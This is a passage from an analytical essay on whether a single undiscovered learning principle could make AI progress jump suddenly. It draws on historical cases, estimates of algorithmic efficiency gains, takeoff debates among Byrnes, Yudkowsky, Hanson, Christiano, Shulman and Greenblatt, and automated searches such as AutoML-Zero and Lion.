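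The discovery of fission led to rapid progress because it provided a working mechanism with an enormous advantage over chemical explosives. Shannon's theorem showed what an ideal code could achieve, but not how to build one that engineers could decode in practice. Solomonoff induction likewise describes an ideal without giving a practical method. To have an effect as sudden as fission's, a new principle of learning would have to come with an efficient procedure and beat present methods by a wide margin. Getting funding would probably cause less delay than it did for fission, since investors already fund ideas as speculative as Safe Superintelligence's.

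### AI's main ideas

The most important ideas in AI took from a few months to several decades to have a large effect, depending partly on when one thinks each idea originated.

| Idea | Earlier form | Large effect | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970, applied influentially to neural networks in 1986 | 2012 | Little at first |
| Deep image network (AlexNet) | 1989 | 2012 | Error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up |
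| Transformer | Attention mechanism, 2014; full design, 2017 | 2020–2022 | About 77 times less training compute at 2017 scale |
| AlphaZero | Learning backgammon by self-play, 1992 | 2017, mainly in games | Passed the leading chess program after four hours of training |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Basic learning rule, 1992 | 2024 | From 12% to 74% on a mathematics contest |

Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation behind backpropagation in 1970. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could teach the inner layers of a neural network to represent useful features. Three years later, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a network that read handwritten digits from the post. But only a minority of researchers took an interest in neural networks until around 2010, when Dan Cireşan and colleagues achieved a record error rate of 0.35% on a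 standard test of handwritten digits. They used ordinary backpropagation, many artificially distorted images and a graphics chip. Researchers had known the principle for decades but lacked the computing power and data to show what it could do.

AlexNet won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best error rate had fallen 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet cut it by another 10.5 points in one year, which was more than four years of progress at the previous rate. This put it about three and a half years ahead of the trend, although two earlier results are very little to base a trend on. AI Impacts also found that the jump amounted to less than ten years of progress.

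Over the next three years, as other teams adopted deep networks, the error rate fell by nearly four percentage points a year, to about 3.6%. By 2019, training a network to match AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute than in 2012. AlexNet shows that a discovery can redirect a whole field without a very large jump in measured performance.

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 for translation. It beat the best previous English-to-German results by more than two points on a standard 100-point scale and took much less computation to train. Older networks such as LSTMs process a text one token at a time, but a Transformer can learn from all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. That five-year delay was short compared with backpropagation's, but developers still had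 to build much larger models before most people noticed the progress.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, with no human examples. It overtook the leading chess program in only four hours, running on thousands of specialised chips. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* mentions a claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity in playing several games with one system. AI Impacts hadn't investigated the claim, and it questioned whether anyone had previously put much effort into that measure. Its computer chess data up to 2018 show no jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but they come from a rating list that didn't include AlphaZero. The method spread slowly beyond games, since few real tasks have perfect rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice.

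### Reasoning models and the acceleration of 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first models in its o1 series, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards chains that lead to answers a computer can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of reinforcement learning alone had raised one model's score on the same contest from 15.6% to 71%.

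The learning rule descends from one that Williams published in 1992. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds. With 64 attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds 15% of the time gets about ten correct answers per problem to learn from, while one that succeeds 0.01% of the time gets about one for every 156 problems. Better base models therefore probably made an old method much more effective.

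Progress also sped up in 2024 on several measures. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year instead of roughly 8. It warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. That length began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. Epoch AI compared four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, one of them based on mathematics tests.

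Reasoning models probably explain much of the acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but by only 6 points a year among other models. This comparison likely exaggerates the effect, because developers moved their best researchers and much of their computing power to reasoning models. This shift could also explain why other models improved more slowly than the earlier rate of 8 points a year.

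The timing is another complication, because the estimated acceleration came five months before the first o1 models. That date comes from fitting two straight lines to noisy data, so it could easily be off by a few months. But better training data and larger budgets may also have contributed, and nobody has separated these causes.

Whatever the cause, the change was mainly in the speed of progress. The index rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 for the full o1 in December, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate. It then kept rising steadily. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that each step is smaller than when GPT-4 led for about a year. So the best recent example of one idea accelerating AI looks more like what happened to superconductors after 1987 than like the nuclear bomb.

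### Where the gains in efficiency came from

Researchers also measure how much computation better algorithms have saved. If a new method matches the performance of an older one with a tenth of the training compute, the gain is tenfold. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain, which equals the amount the older method would have needed.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The total gain was about 22,000-fold. MIT CSAIL notes that these figures cover text prediction, so they don't capture progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

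At this pace, measuring jumps in years can make an enormous advance look small. A discovery that made training 1,000 times cheaper overnight would equal only about six and a half years of progress, so AI Impacts wouldn't count it as even a moderate discontinuity, even though it could transform the industry.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as its optimiser or the way it represents word order, and measured how much extra compute the altered network needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a 21.7-fold gain. Combining the improvements in one network gave only a 7.9-fold gain, so their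 benefits partly overlapped.

The total rose to about 76 after adding rough estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. That still left a roughly 290-fold gap.

Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale, because the Transformer has a better scaling exponent than the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of several sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

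They then extended the trends for both designs to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, well below that of the largest models. The next table shows how they divide the gain. The shares use logarithms because gains multiply. For example, two successive tenfold gains would each count for half of a hundredfold gain.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
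| LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The result supports the idea that a few discoveries matter much more than the rest, but it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 estimate is for about 10²². Epoch AI described an earlier version of the work as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs could shrink the measured gap between the two designs.

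Some independent evidence suggests that gains can grow with scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI found that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most also work best with a lot of compute.

If the pattern is real, some of the past rate of algorithmic progress could come from scaling up an earlier discovery rather than from new ones. If developers had invented nothing after the Transformer and just built larger versions, the newer models would still seem more efficient every year compared with LSTMs of the same size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, scaled up at the historical pace, gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, its advantage stays at twofold, so it shows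 no further progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against predicting future algorithmic progress from the past rate.

This also affects whether the Transformer counts as a jump. A 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found, but that rate already includes the Transformer and its growing benefits. If ordinary improvements add about 30% a year, the same gain equals about 17 years of progress.

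### Estimates for recent models

More recent estimates of the rate of progress are higher but just as uncertain. In Epoch AI's newsletter, a coauthor of the 2024 study guesses that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The coauthor also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the estimated rate might be up to nine times slower.

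MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an earlier model fell 16-fold to 60-fold per year. Progress looks faster if the earlier model was inefficient. The estimate also includes training after the initial text prediction, which helps explain why it is so much higher than the one for 2012 to 2023.

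A tenfold yearly gain would compound to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI doubts that changes in network design can explain so much and thinks that better data probably account for a large part. One source of better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so Epoch AI isn't sure that better data can explain the gain.

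Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, estimates that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's correction, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He rejects the view that a long series of algorithmic improvements has multiplied into huge gains. He agrees that language models have improved enormously, but attributes much of this to better data, reinforcement learning, longer inputs and software that makes fuller use of the hardware. He argues that the savings from such software have a ceiling, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip.

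As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests but costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from learning algorithms and 2.5 from other optimisations. He guessed these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says that he has no experience of training language models.

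Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has much more experience and describes progress very differently. He wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements, many of which raise efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2 and a few by about 10. He guessed that together they make training about four times more efficient each year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, for example by treating the work needed to run a new chip well as algorithmic progress when the chip's extra power already counts as hardware progress. Outsiders can't settle this, because companies keep most of their recent methods secret.

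Byrnes suggests that if developers of Transformers came close to the best possible efficiency within a few years, developers of a new AI design might too, in which case most of its power would arrive early. He doesn't consider one example strong evidence. Developers also didn't correct a basic mistake in how they trained Transformers until 2022, five years after the design appeared.

### Sutton's lesson and Hanson's small steps

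Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform other methods by a large margin. He wrote that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method that can use faster computers overtakes those systems. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

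Backpropagation and AlphaZero fit this history well, and so does the Transformer's larger advantage at scale. But Sutton's lesson understates how much the choice of general method can matter. LSTMs, like Transformers, learn from data and contain no rules of grammar. If the 352-fold estimate is right, matching Transformers by enlarging LSTMs would have taken hundreds of times more compute.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small steps, in AI as in other fields. Part of his evidence is that citations are distributed among papers with similar inequality across academic fields, after adjusting for each field's average. If AI research depended unusually heavily on a few great insights, he would expect its citations to be unusually concentrated. Samuel Hollander's 1965 study of DuPont's rayon factories also gives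 some support, since he found that minor technical changes accounted for most of the fall in costs at most plants.

AI Impacts found that large jumps contributed only 14% of progress, even in trends chosen for their jumps, which also supports Hanson's view. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain to a single invention, which supports the opposite view, but their result covers only the efficiency of text prediction at a scale they didn't test. Citations are a poor measure of practical effect, since a famous paper may not be useful. The evidence fits a mixed picture, in which small steps provide most progress in most technologies but a rare new design can account for most of the progress on one important measure.

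On Sutton's view, an undiscovered principle of learning would be simple and general, replace parts that people now design by hand, and gain an advantage as computers became more powerful. In small experiments it might look no better than existing methods, or even worse, as Gundlach and colleagues warn. On Hanson's view, the principle would more likely be one useful contribution among many. Its first version would beat its rivals narrowly, if at all, and many people would have to refine it before it made a large difference.

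Researchers could test these expectations by training a new method at several scales and removing its parts one at a time. If its advantage grew steadily with compute and disappeared when they removed a single part, the result would favour Sutton. Neither account predicts the design that Byrnes expects, which would reach human level with about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Such a design would have little precedent in AI, because the field's main ideas had their largest effects in systems that used more compute than earlier ones.

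## How a discovery could turn into a sudden jump

Suppose somebody does find the missing principle. Whether AI then leaps ahead or just improves a little faster depends on how much work remains and how much effort goes into it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this as a simple relation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation effort}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

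Optimisation effort is the skilled work that people or other AIs put into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a system, and each unit of improvement takes 500 person-years. They make two units of improvement a year. If a discovery cuts the work per unit to 5 person-years, the same researchers make 200 units a year.

A hundred times as much effort would have the same effect, and many forecasters expect fast progress to come from increased effort. They think recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs will take over AI research and increase the effort even faster. Byrnes instead expects a discovery to make recalcitrance low, so that progress would be fast without any extra effort.

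The relation helps sort arguments but can't produce a forecast, because nobody has a unit for intelligence or a way to measure recalcitrance in advance. Recalcitrance also changes, since a new method usually allows some easy improvements at first and researchers soon use them up. A jump requires recalcitrance to stay low from the first working version to a system that can do important work.

### From demonstration to copies

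A new principle would probably first appear in a small experiment. If the experiment were cheap and the result striking, such as a network that learned as much as a child from as few words, other teams could repeat it within days. But a method with a better scaling exponent might show no advantage in a small experiment. Byrnes also points out that a new method will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something language models can't. A slow start could make the later jump more sudden, because the method might improve for years while few people followed it.

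The next stage is making the method work at scale. Developers of Transformers took five years to find the right balance between model size and data, and a new kind of learner would have its own settings to tune. It might also run poorly on existing chips. One commenter on Byrnes's post argues that the brain's main advantage is moving signals between connections, and that matching it would take about 5,000 modern graphics chips, though the figure came from an AI model and the commenter hadn't checked it. Byrnes expects this stage to go quickly if the method resembles the brain's. Neuroscientists have written some 100,000 papers on the brain's details, and he thinks engineers could easily use them once they understood the main idea.

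Training could then be very fast, because companies have already built huge data centres for language models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explains 80–90% of the performance differences among the leading ones. If compute mattered as much for the new method, a company could train it in a large data centre and get a much better system almost at once. The main risk of delay is that the system may need experience that can't be sped up, such as handling real objects or seeing the results of a business decision.

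Copying is the fastest stage. A human expert takes decades to train, but a trained network is a file that can be copied. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that twice as many computers can run two copies of an AI worker on different jobs. Byrnes expects the world's chips to be able to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs by the time anyone invents one.

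AI Impacts doubts that copying can cause a discontinuity by itself, because all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each already has one that is only slightly worse. Copying multiplies the effect of a jump only if the new system is much better than what it replaces.

### Byrnes's scenario

*Foom & Doom 1* gives one of the most detailed accounts of how a discovery could cause a jump. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like learning method will arrive in 5 to 25 years. Shortly before it becomes powerful, he expects it to be about as obscure as probabilistic programming is today, with a few good results and some enthusiastic supporters. Once it does something clearly relevant to human-level AI, he thinks that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2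 years of calendar time. The lower limit is zero because a single training run might produce the first impressive system and the first superintelligent one within the same week.

By contrast, Byrnes says that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, allows millions of person-years of research for the same advance.

Byrnes guesses that training will take roughly one gaming graphics card. He also puts the requirement at a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². A top gaming card does around 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it would take about three years at full speed, which is longer than the "many months" he suggests. But he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and to train a system to adult human level in a couple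 of weeks. Ten H100s would take about 23 days at full speed, which roughly agrees with his estimate.

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. That would still be roughly true if his estimate were somewhat too low. Another commenter puts the brain's computation over a lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

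The scenario doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research would already have the general competence that matters, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

He compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, which learned from scratch instead of copying people. He argues that reaching the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took little more. Language models get useful abilities quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work out nearly everything for itself, so any flaw that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing useful intellectual work. Once it could do such work, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, and merge what its copies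 had learned.

The most important premise is that the method becomes impressive only when it is nearly finished. If an unfinished version is already useful, companies will sell it and improve it in public, and progress will come in steps. Byrnes also assumes that the new method will keep improving well past the human level and that language models won't reach superintelligence first. He states the second assumption as his belief, without arguing for it in the post. Cheap training would let many more groups take part, but it isn't necessary for a jump, because a method that needed a large data centre could use one that already exists.

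### How many years of progress a gain is worth

Suppose a discovery makes training 1,000 times more efficient. The size of the discontinuity depends on how fast effective compute was already growing. If training compute grows 5 times a year and better algorithms make it 3 times as effective, effective compute grows 15 times a year. A one-off gain of G is then worth this many years of progress:

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln G}{\ln 15}$$

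A 1,000-fold gain would equal 6.91/2.71, or about two and a half years of progress. A ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of 15¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹¹. The earlier figure of six and a half years was higher because it was based only on progress in algorithms and left out growth in compute.

Developers have been increasing the compute for leading models by about four to five times a year, but how fast algorithms improve is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of running models rather than training them. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes most of that price drop to distillation. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates only 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI published a much higher estimate of up to 60 times a year. A commenter on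 MIRI's analysis objects that the result depends heavily on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which later models could easily match with less compute.

The table shows how much these disagreements matter if compute grows 5 times a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source | Value of a 1,000-fold gain | Gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, without the Transformer and Chinchilla | 3.7 years | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
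| 1.6× | Gundlach | 3.3 years | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | 5.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 10× | Epoch AI's newsletter | 1.8 years | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 60× | MIRI, highest estimate | 1.2 years | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |

Even at the slowest rate, a ten-year jump would take a gain of more than 100 million-fold. A slowdown in compute growth would change the result more. If each year compute only doubled and algorithms improved 1.6-fold, a 1,000-fold gain would be worth about six years, and a ten-year jump would take a gain of about 110,000-fold. The same discovery is therefore a bigger discontinuity when the field is progressing more slowly.

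Byrnes's scenario is also less extreme on this measure than it sounds. If a language model trained with 10²⁷ operations could do everything his system could do with 2 × 10²², the gain would be 50,000-fold. That is about four years of progress at a rate of 15-fold per year.

However, this calculation assumes that the old method could do the same things with enough compute. Suppose that language models' success rate on some task approaches 60% as compute grows but never passes it, and a new method reaches 80%. No amount of compute would let the old method catch up, so the gain in effective compute is infinite and its value in years is undefined. Byrnes expects something like this, because he thinks language models will never be able to found and run large companies on their own. In such cases, it makes more sense to measure the jump by the success rate or the value of the work.

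AI Impacts considers a similar possibility, in which a new technology starts at a high level on a measure that had seen no earlier progress. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and no smaller flying machines led up to it. But AI Impacts notes that few people care about the width of flying machines. If a new ability mattered, it should also affect some broader measure that people had already been improving, such as how well a company turns resources into profit. A jump that didn't shift any of these measures from its trend would be of little interest. This test is sensible, but profits and other broad measures may respond too slowly to give much warning.

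### The "one algorithm" argument

AI Impacts calls the argument that intelligence is simple enough to discover in very few steps, perhaps one, "one algorithm". If intelligence is also very valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress, so finding an unknown algorithm might cause a discontinuity. But if researchers already have the algorithm, they mostly need enough hardware, which usually comes gradually.

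AI Impacts considers the argument weak. People have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare, so even an unusually simple invention probably won't cause one. It would change its mind if it saw strong reasons to think that intelligence is simple even compared with other inventions, and that very simple inventions cause jumps more often than it has found.

How seriously to take the possibility of a jump depends on the period considered. If a trend normally has a 0.1% chance of a large jump each year, and a simple principle made a jump ten times as likely, the chance would be 1% a year, or about 22% over 25 years. A jump would still be unlikely over that period, but the possibility would be worth taking into account.

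In a 2021 discussion, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned the use of base rates. He argued that in 1800, the history of boats and buildings would hardly have helped anyone predict the power of a bomb based on entirely new physics. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that a new mechanism should change the estimate, but he saw no sign that human intelligence differs from neural networks as fundamentally as fission differs from a chemical explosion. The base rate is therefore a better guide if the missing principle is an improvement on present methods than if it is an entirely new mechanism.

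### Weaker versions and crowded industries

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks that weaker versions of a powerful technology nearly always come first. He expects very powerful AIs to transform the economy before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. Specifically, he predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

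He also argues that few simple, valuable ideas remain undiscovered in large industries. The Wright brothers could get ahead because few people were working on aeroplanes, and the first ones were worth very little. Thousands of well-paid researchers now work on AI, so somebody would probably have noticed a small idea with a large and immediate payoff. AI Impacts adds that companies will pay for a large benefit before it becomes cheap. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed a certain speed, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but the guns' value for money would hardly change.

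Yudkowsky answers that some discoveries need only a small group, and that adding people to a core research team rarely helps much beyond about 50. A reader of *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a transcript from 2021, gives the example of DeepL, a translation company that had far fewer researchers and computers than Google. The reader found DeepL's translations noticeably better, but then found that published comparisons disagreed. Even if DeepL was ahead, it had only improved on an existing product, which is much less than Yudkowsky's argument needs.

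Human evolution seems to be a better example of a jump. Humans and chimpanzees split recently by evolutionary standards, but only humans developed science. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science. If it had been, it might well have produced chimp-sized brains that were fairly good at science long before human-sized ones. AI companies do aim for this kind of ability, so they are more likely to find and sell the intermediate versions.

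Yudkowsky thought that some ancestor of primates or birds had acquired a change that let its descendants' brains improve more with size. In the same transcript, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asks why the equivalent step in AI must lie in the future. She suggests that it might have been the invention of neural networks or backpropagation. The argument from evolution can't rule this out, because it suggests at most that such a step exists, not that it is still to come.

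### The "separate, additional miracle"

Shulman agrees with Yudkowsky that progress will eventually be very fast. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, less than a year after AI reaches a broadly human level. But he thinks language models and similar systems could reach that level gradually, by making up for weaker general reasoning with their huge experience, and would produce a lot of economic value along the way. He says a secret algorithm that caused an unprecedented leap at just that moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

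Bensinger replied that there is only one event. If people invent general intelligence at a particular time, the same invention lets an AI do physics, chemistry and AI research, and an intelligence explosion follows from it. Byrnes avoids the coincidence in another way, because the jump he describes doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

Both replies work only if present methods aren't already leading to AIs that can do most AI research. If they are, a new principle would have to arrive within a short period to be the main cause of the jump, so Shulman's objection is a good one. AIs might also find the principle themselves during that period, but the discovery would then be a result of the acceleration as well as a cause.

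Shulman also said he would change his mind and agree with Yudkowsky if one group's discovery, rather than greater spending, made the error of AI systems on programming or university-level mathematics problems suddenly fall far below its trend. The drop would have to be much larger than the one the Transformer caused. Yudkowsky accepted that such drops were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, though he didn't predict any for the next three years.

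### Greenblatt's objections and the missing bottleneck

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research applied the argument about weaker versions to Byrnes's scenario. He expects developers to combine an early version of the new method with language models, so that its benefits arrive gradually. He also thinks the method will first work on a massive scale. He expects someone to use a large computing cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

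Byrnes doubts that the combination would help. People usually ask about things they hear but don't understand, and he thinks they would learn less if part of their brain made them repeat those things instead. Greenblatt answers that people also learn a great deal from one another, and that developers only have to find some way to use human data, even if the brain doesn't use it that way. Greenblatt's position seems stronger here, because progress would be more gradual if even one combination worked.

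They also disagree about AlphaZero. Greenblatt measures its progress in standard deviations, which describe how widely players' skill varies around the average. He estimates that ten times more compute raised AlphaZero by 2 to 4 standard deviations among human Go players. At that rate, going from a skilled player (2 above average) to far beyond the best human (7.5 above) would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute near the level of top experts, so the same climb would take about 38,000 times more. Before AlphaZero, AI also took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go.

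Byrnes argues that gradual accounts of this kind can't apply to every ingredient. A critic can say that developers will already have used any one ingredient, such as speed or the number of copies, to make up for weaknesses elsewhere before AI reaches the human level. But if progress is slow, some bottleneck must be slowing it down. That bottleneck has to let the system do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Byrnes can't think of anything that would do this.

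Greenblatt says a newly discovered algorithm might be inefficient at first. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Until it reached the brain's efficiency, progress would depend on how quickly companies could get more chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take a little over six years.

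This is a plausible bottleneck, but it may not delay the first powerful system for long. At the 2025 price of $200,000 for a human lifetime's worth of computing, a system that needed 1,000 times as much would cost $200 million, which the largest AI companies can afford. The first powerful system could then be expensive and controlled by a few companies. This would be more gradual than Byrnes's scenario, but it could still be sudden for people outside those companies.

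Byrnes considers one other possible bottleneck, thousands of small problems instead of one large one, but rejects it because he believes that intelligence has a simple core. His answer to the critics therefore relies on the premise they dispute. He adds that dependence on training data and expensive experiments slowed the development of language models but wouldn't affect his method. Cheap experiments would help with small problems too, but only if researchers could tell from small systems what a large one needs.

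### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the number of insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated much the same question in 2008, whether one AI project could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, in blog essays later collected in a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to make better tools until it can beat everyone else. He compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who hoped his team's software would make the team better at writing software. The team was far ahead of its time, but its progress never accelerated sharply. Hanson thinks a powerful AI will need many innovations, which different groups will find and share or sell, while Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough.

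The wiki page *Secret sauce for intelligence* describes this as a dispute over how "lumpy" AI progress is. For example, suppose AI has to become a million times more efficient, and efficiency normally grows 15-fold a year. If two insights provide the whole gain, each multiplies efficiency by 1,000, equivalent to about two and a half years of progress. If 60 insights provide it, each multiplies efficiency by about 1.26, equivalent to one month. A group that kept one insight secret would have a huge lead in the first case but hardly any in the second.

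Yudkowsky later tried to make the dispute more quantitative in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its central question is how much extra intelligence an AI gets from each investment in its own thinking, and whether it can reinvest the gain. He argues there that our ancestors' brains kept growing because additional brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably as the brain's wiring improved. This would support rising returns to intelligence. But wiring that improved over such a long period suggests a series of innovations as much as one great insight.

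### A new principle or a last component

The "missing gear" described earlier, a small last component that makes the existing parts work, could also cause a jump without any new principle. In Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, an AI goes from below human level to far above it as soon as programmers find one insight they had long missed.

One candidate is the ability to keep learning after training. *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* suggests that skill at learning how to learn could be the "secret sauce" because small differences become enormous over time. If one system improved by 1% a week and another by 2%, the second would be only about 10% ahead after ten weeks, but about 13 times as capable after five years, on whatever scale the percentages refer to. Compounding can therefore produce a very large gap, but observers would have time to notice it growing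 unless each round of learning were very short.

A last missing component could take effect even faster than a new principle, because the models, data centres and customers would already be in place and developers could skip most of the work of scaling up. But it might bring no further gains once it had fixed a particular weakness, whereas a better learning principle should keep helping as researchers applied it to new problems.

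Researchers could tell a general principle from a last missing component by testing the discovery in another system. A general principle should help a small network learn from scratch in several fields, even without the rest of the original system. A last component would help little on its own but a great deal in a system that already had the other parts. A last component would therefore benefit the companies with the largest systems first, while a small group could use a new principle if training is as cheap as Byrnes expects.

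## Machine search for better learning algorithms

People have come up with all the ideas in AI so far, but a computer can also search for learning algorithms. Researchers first define a set of candidates, such as all programs that use certain mathematical operations. The computer trains small models with some of these candidates and scores the models on new data. It then keeps the best candidates, changes them slightly and tests them again, often thousands of times. If a compact principle of learning remains undiscovered, such a search might find it before a person does.

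### Evolving an algorithm from nothing

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs and 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The operations did not include derivatives or any concept from machine learning. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the correct answers. The computer repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best one with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the collection.

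Good programs were extremely rare. Even for fitting simple linear data, with the choice of operations narrowed to make the search easier, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard method.

In one experiment, the programs had to imitate small neural networks with random weights. When there was one network to imitate, the best program stored that network's weights. When there were 100, stored weights no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation. This was a real rediscovery, but the researchers had again limited the operations to those that such a network needs.

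The researchers then allowed many more operations and used small image tasks, such as telling one kind of object from another. The best evolved program got 84.06% right, compared with 82.22% for a simple two-layer network. It used known techniques, such as combining the weights from many training steps. When they allowed only a few passes through the data, all 30 searches produced programs that lowered the learning rate during training, a technique engineers already knew. With ten times as many passes, only three of 30 searches did.

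### The Lion optimiser

Three years later, another Google team searched for a better optimiser, the part of a training program that decides how far to move each parameter. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, first tried two million random programs, but all were clearly worse than AdamW, a standard version of Adam. They therefore started the evolution from AdamW itself. After some simplification by hand, the result was Lion:

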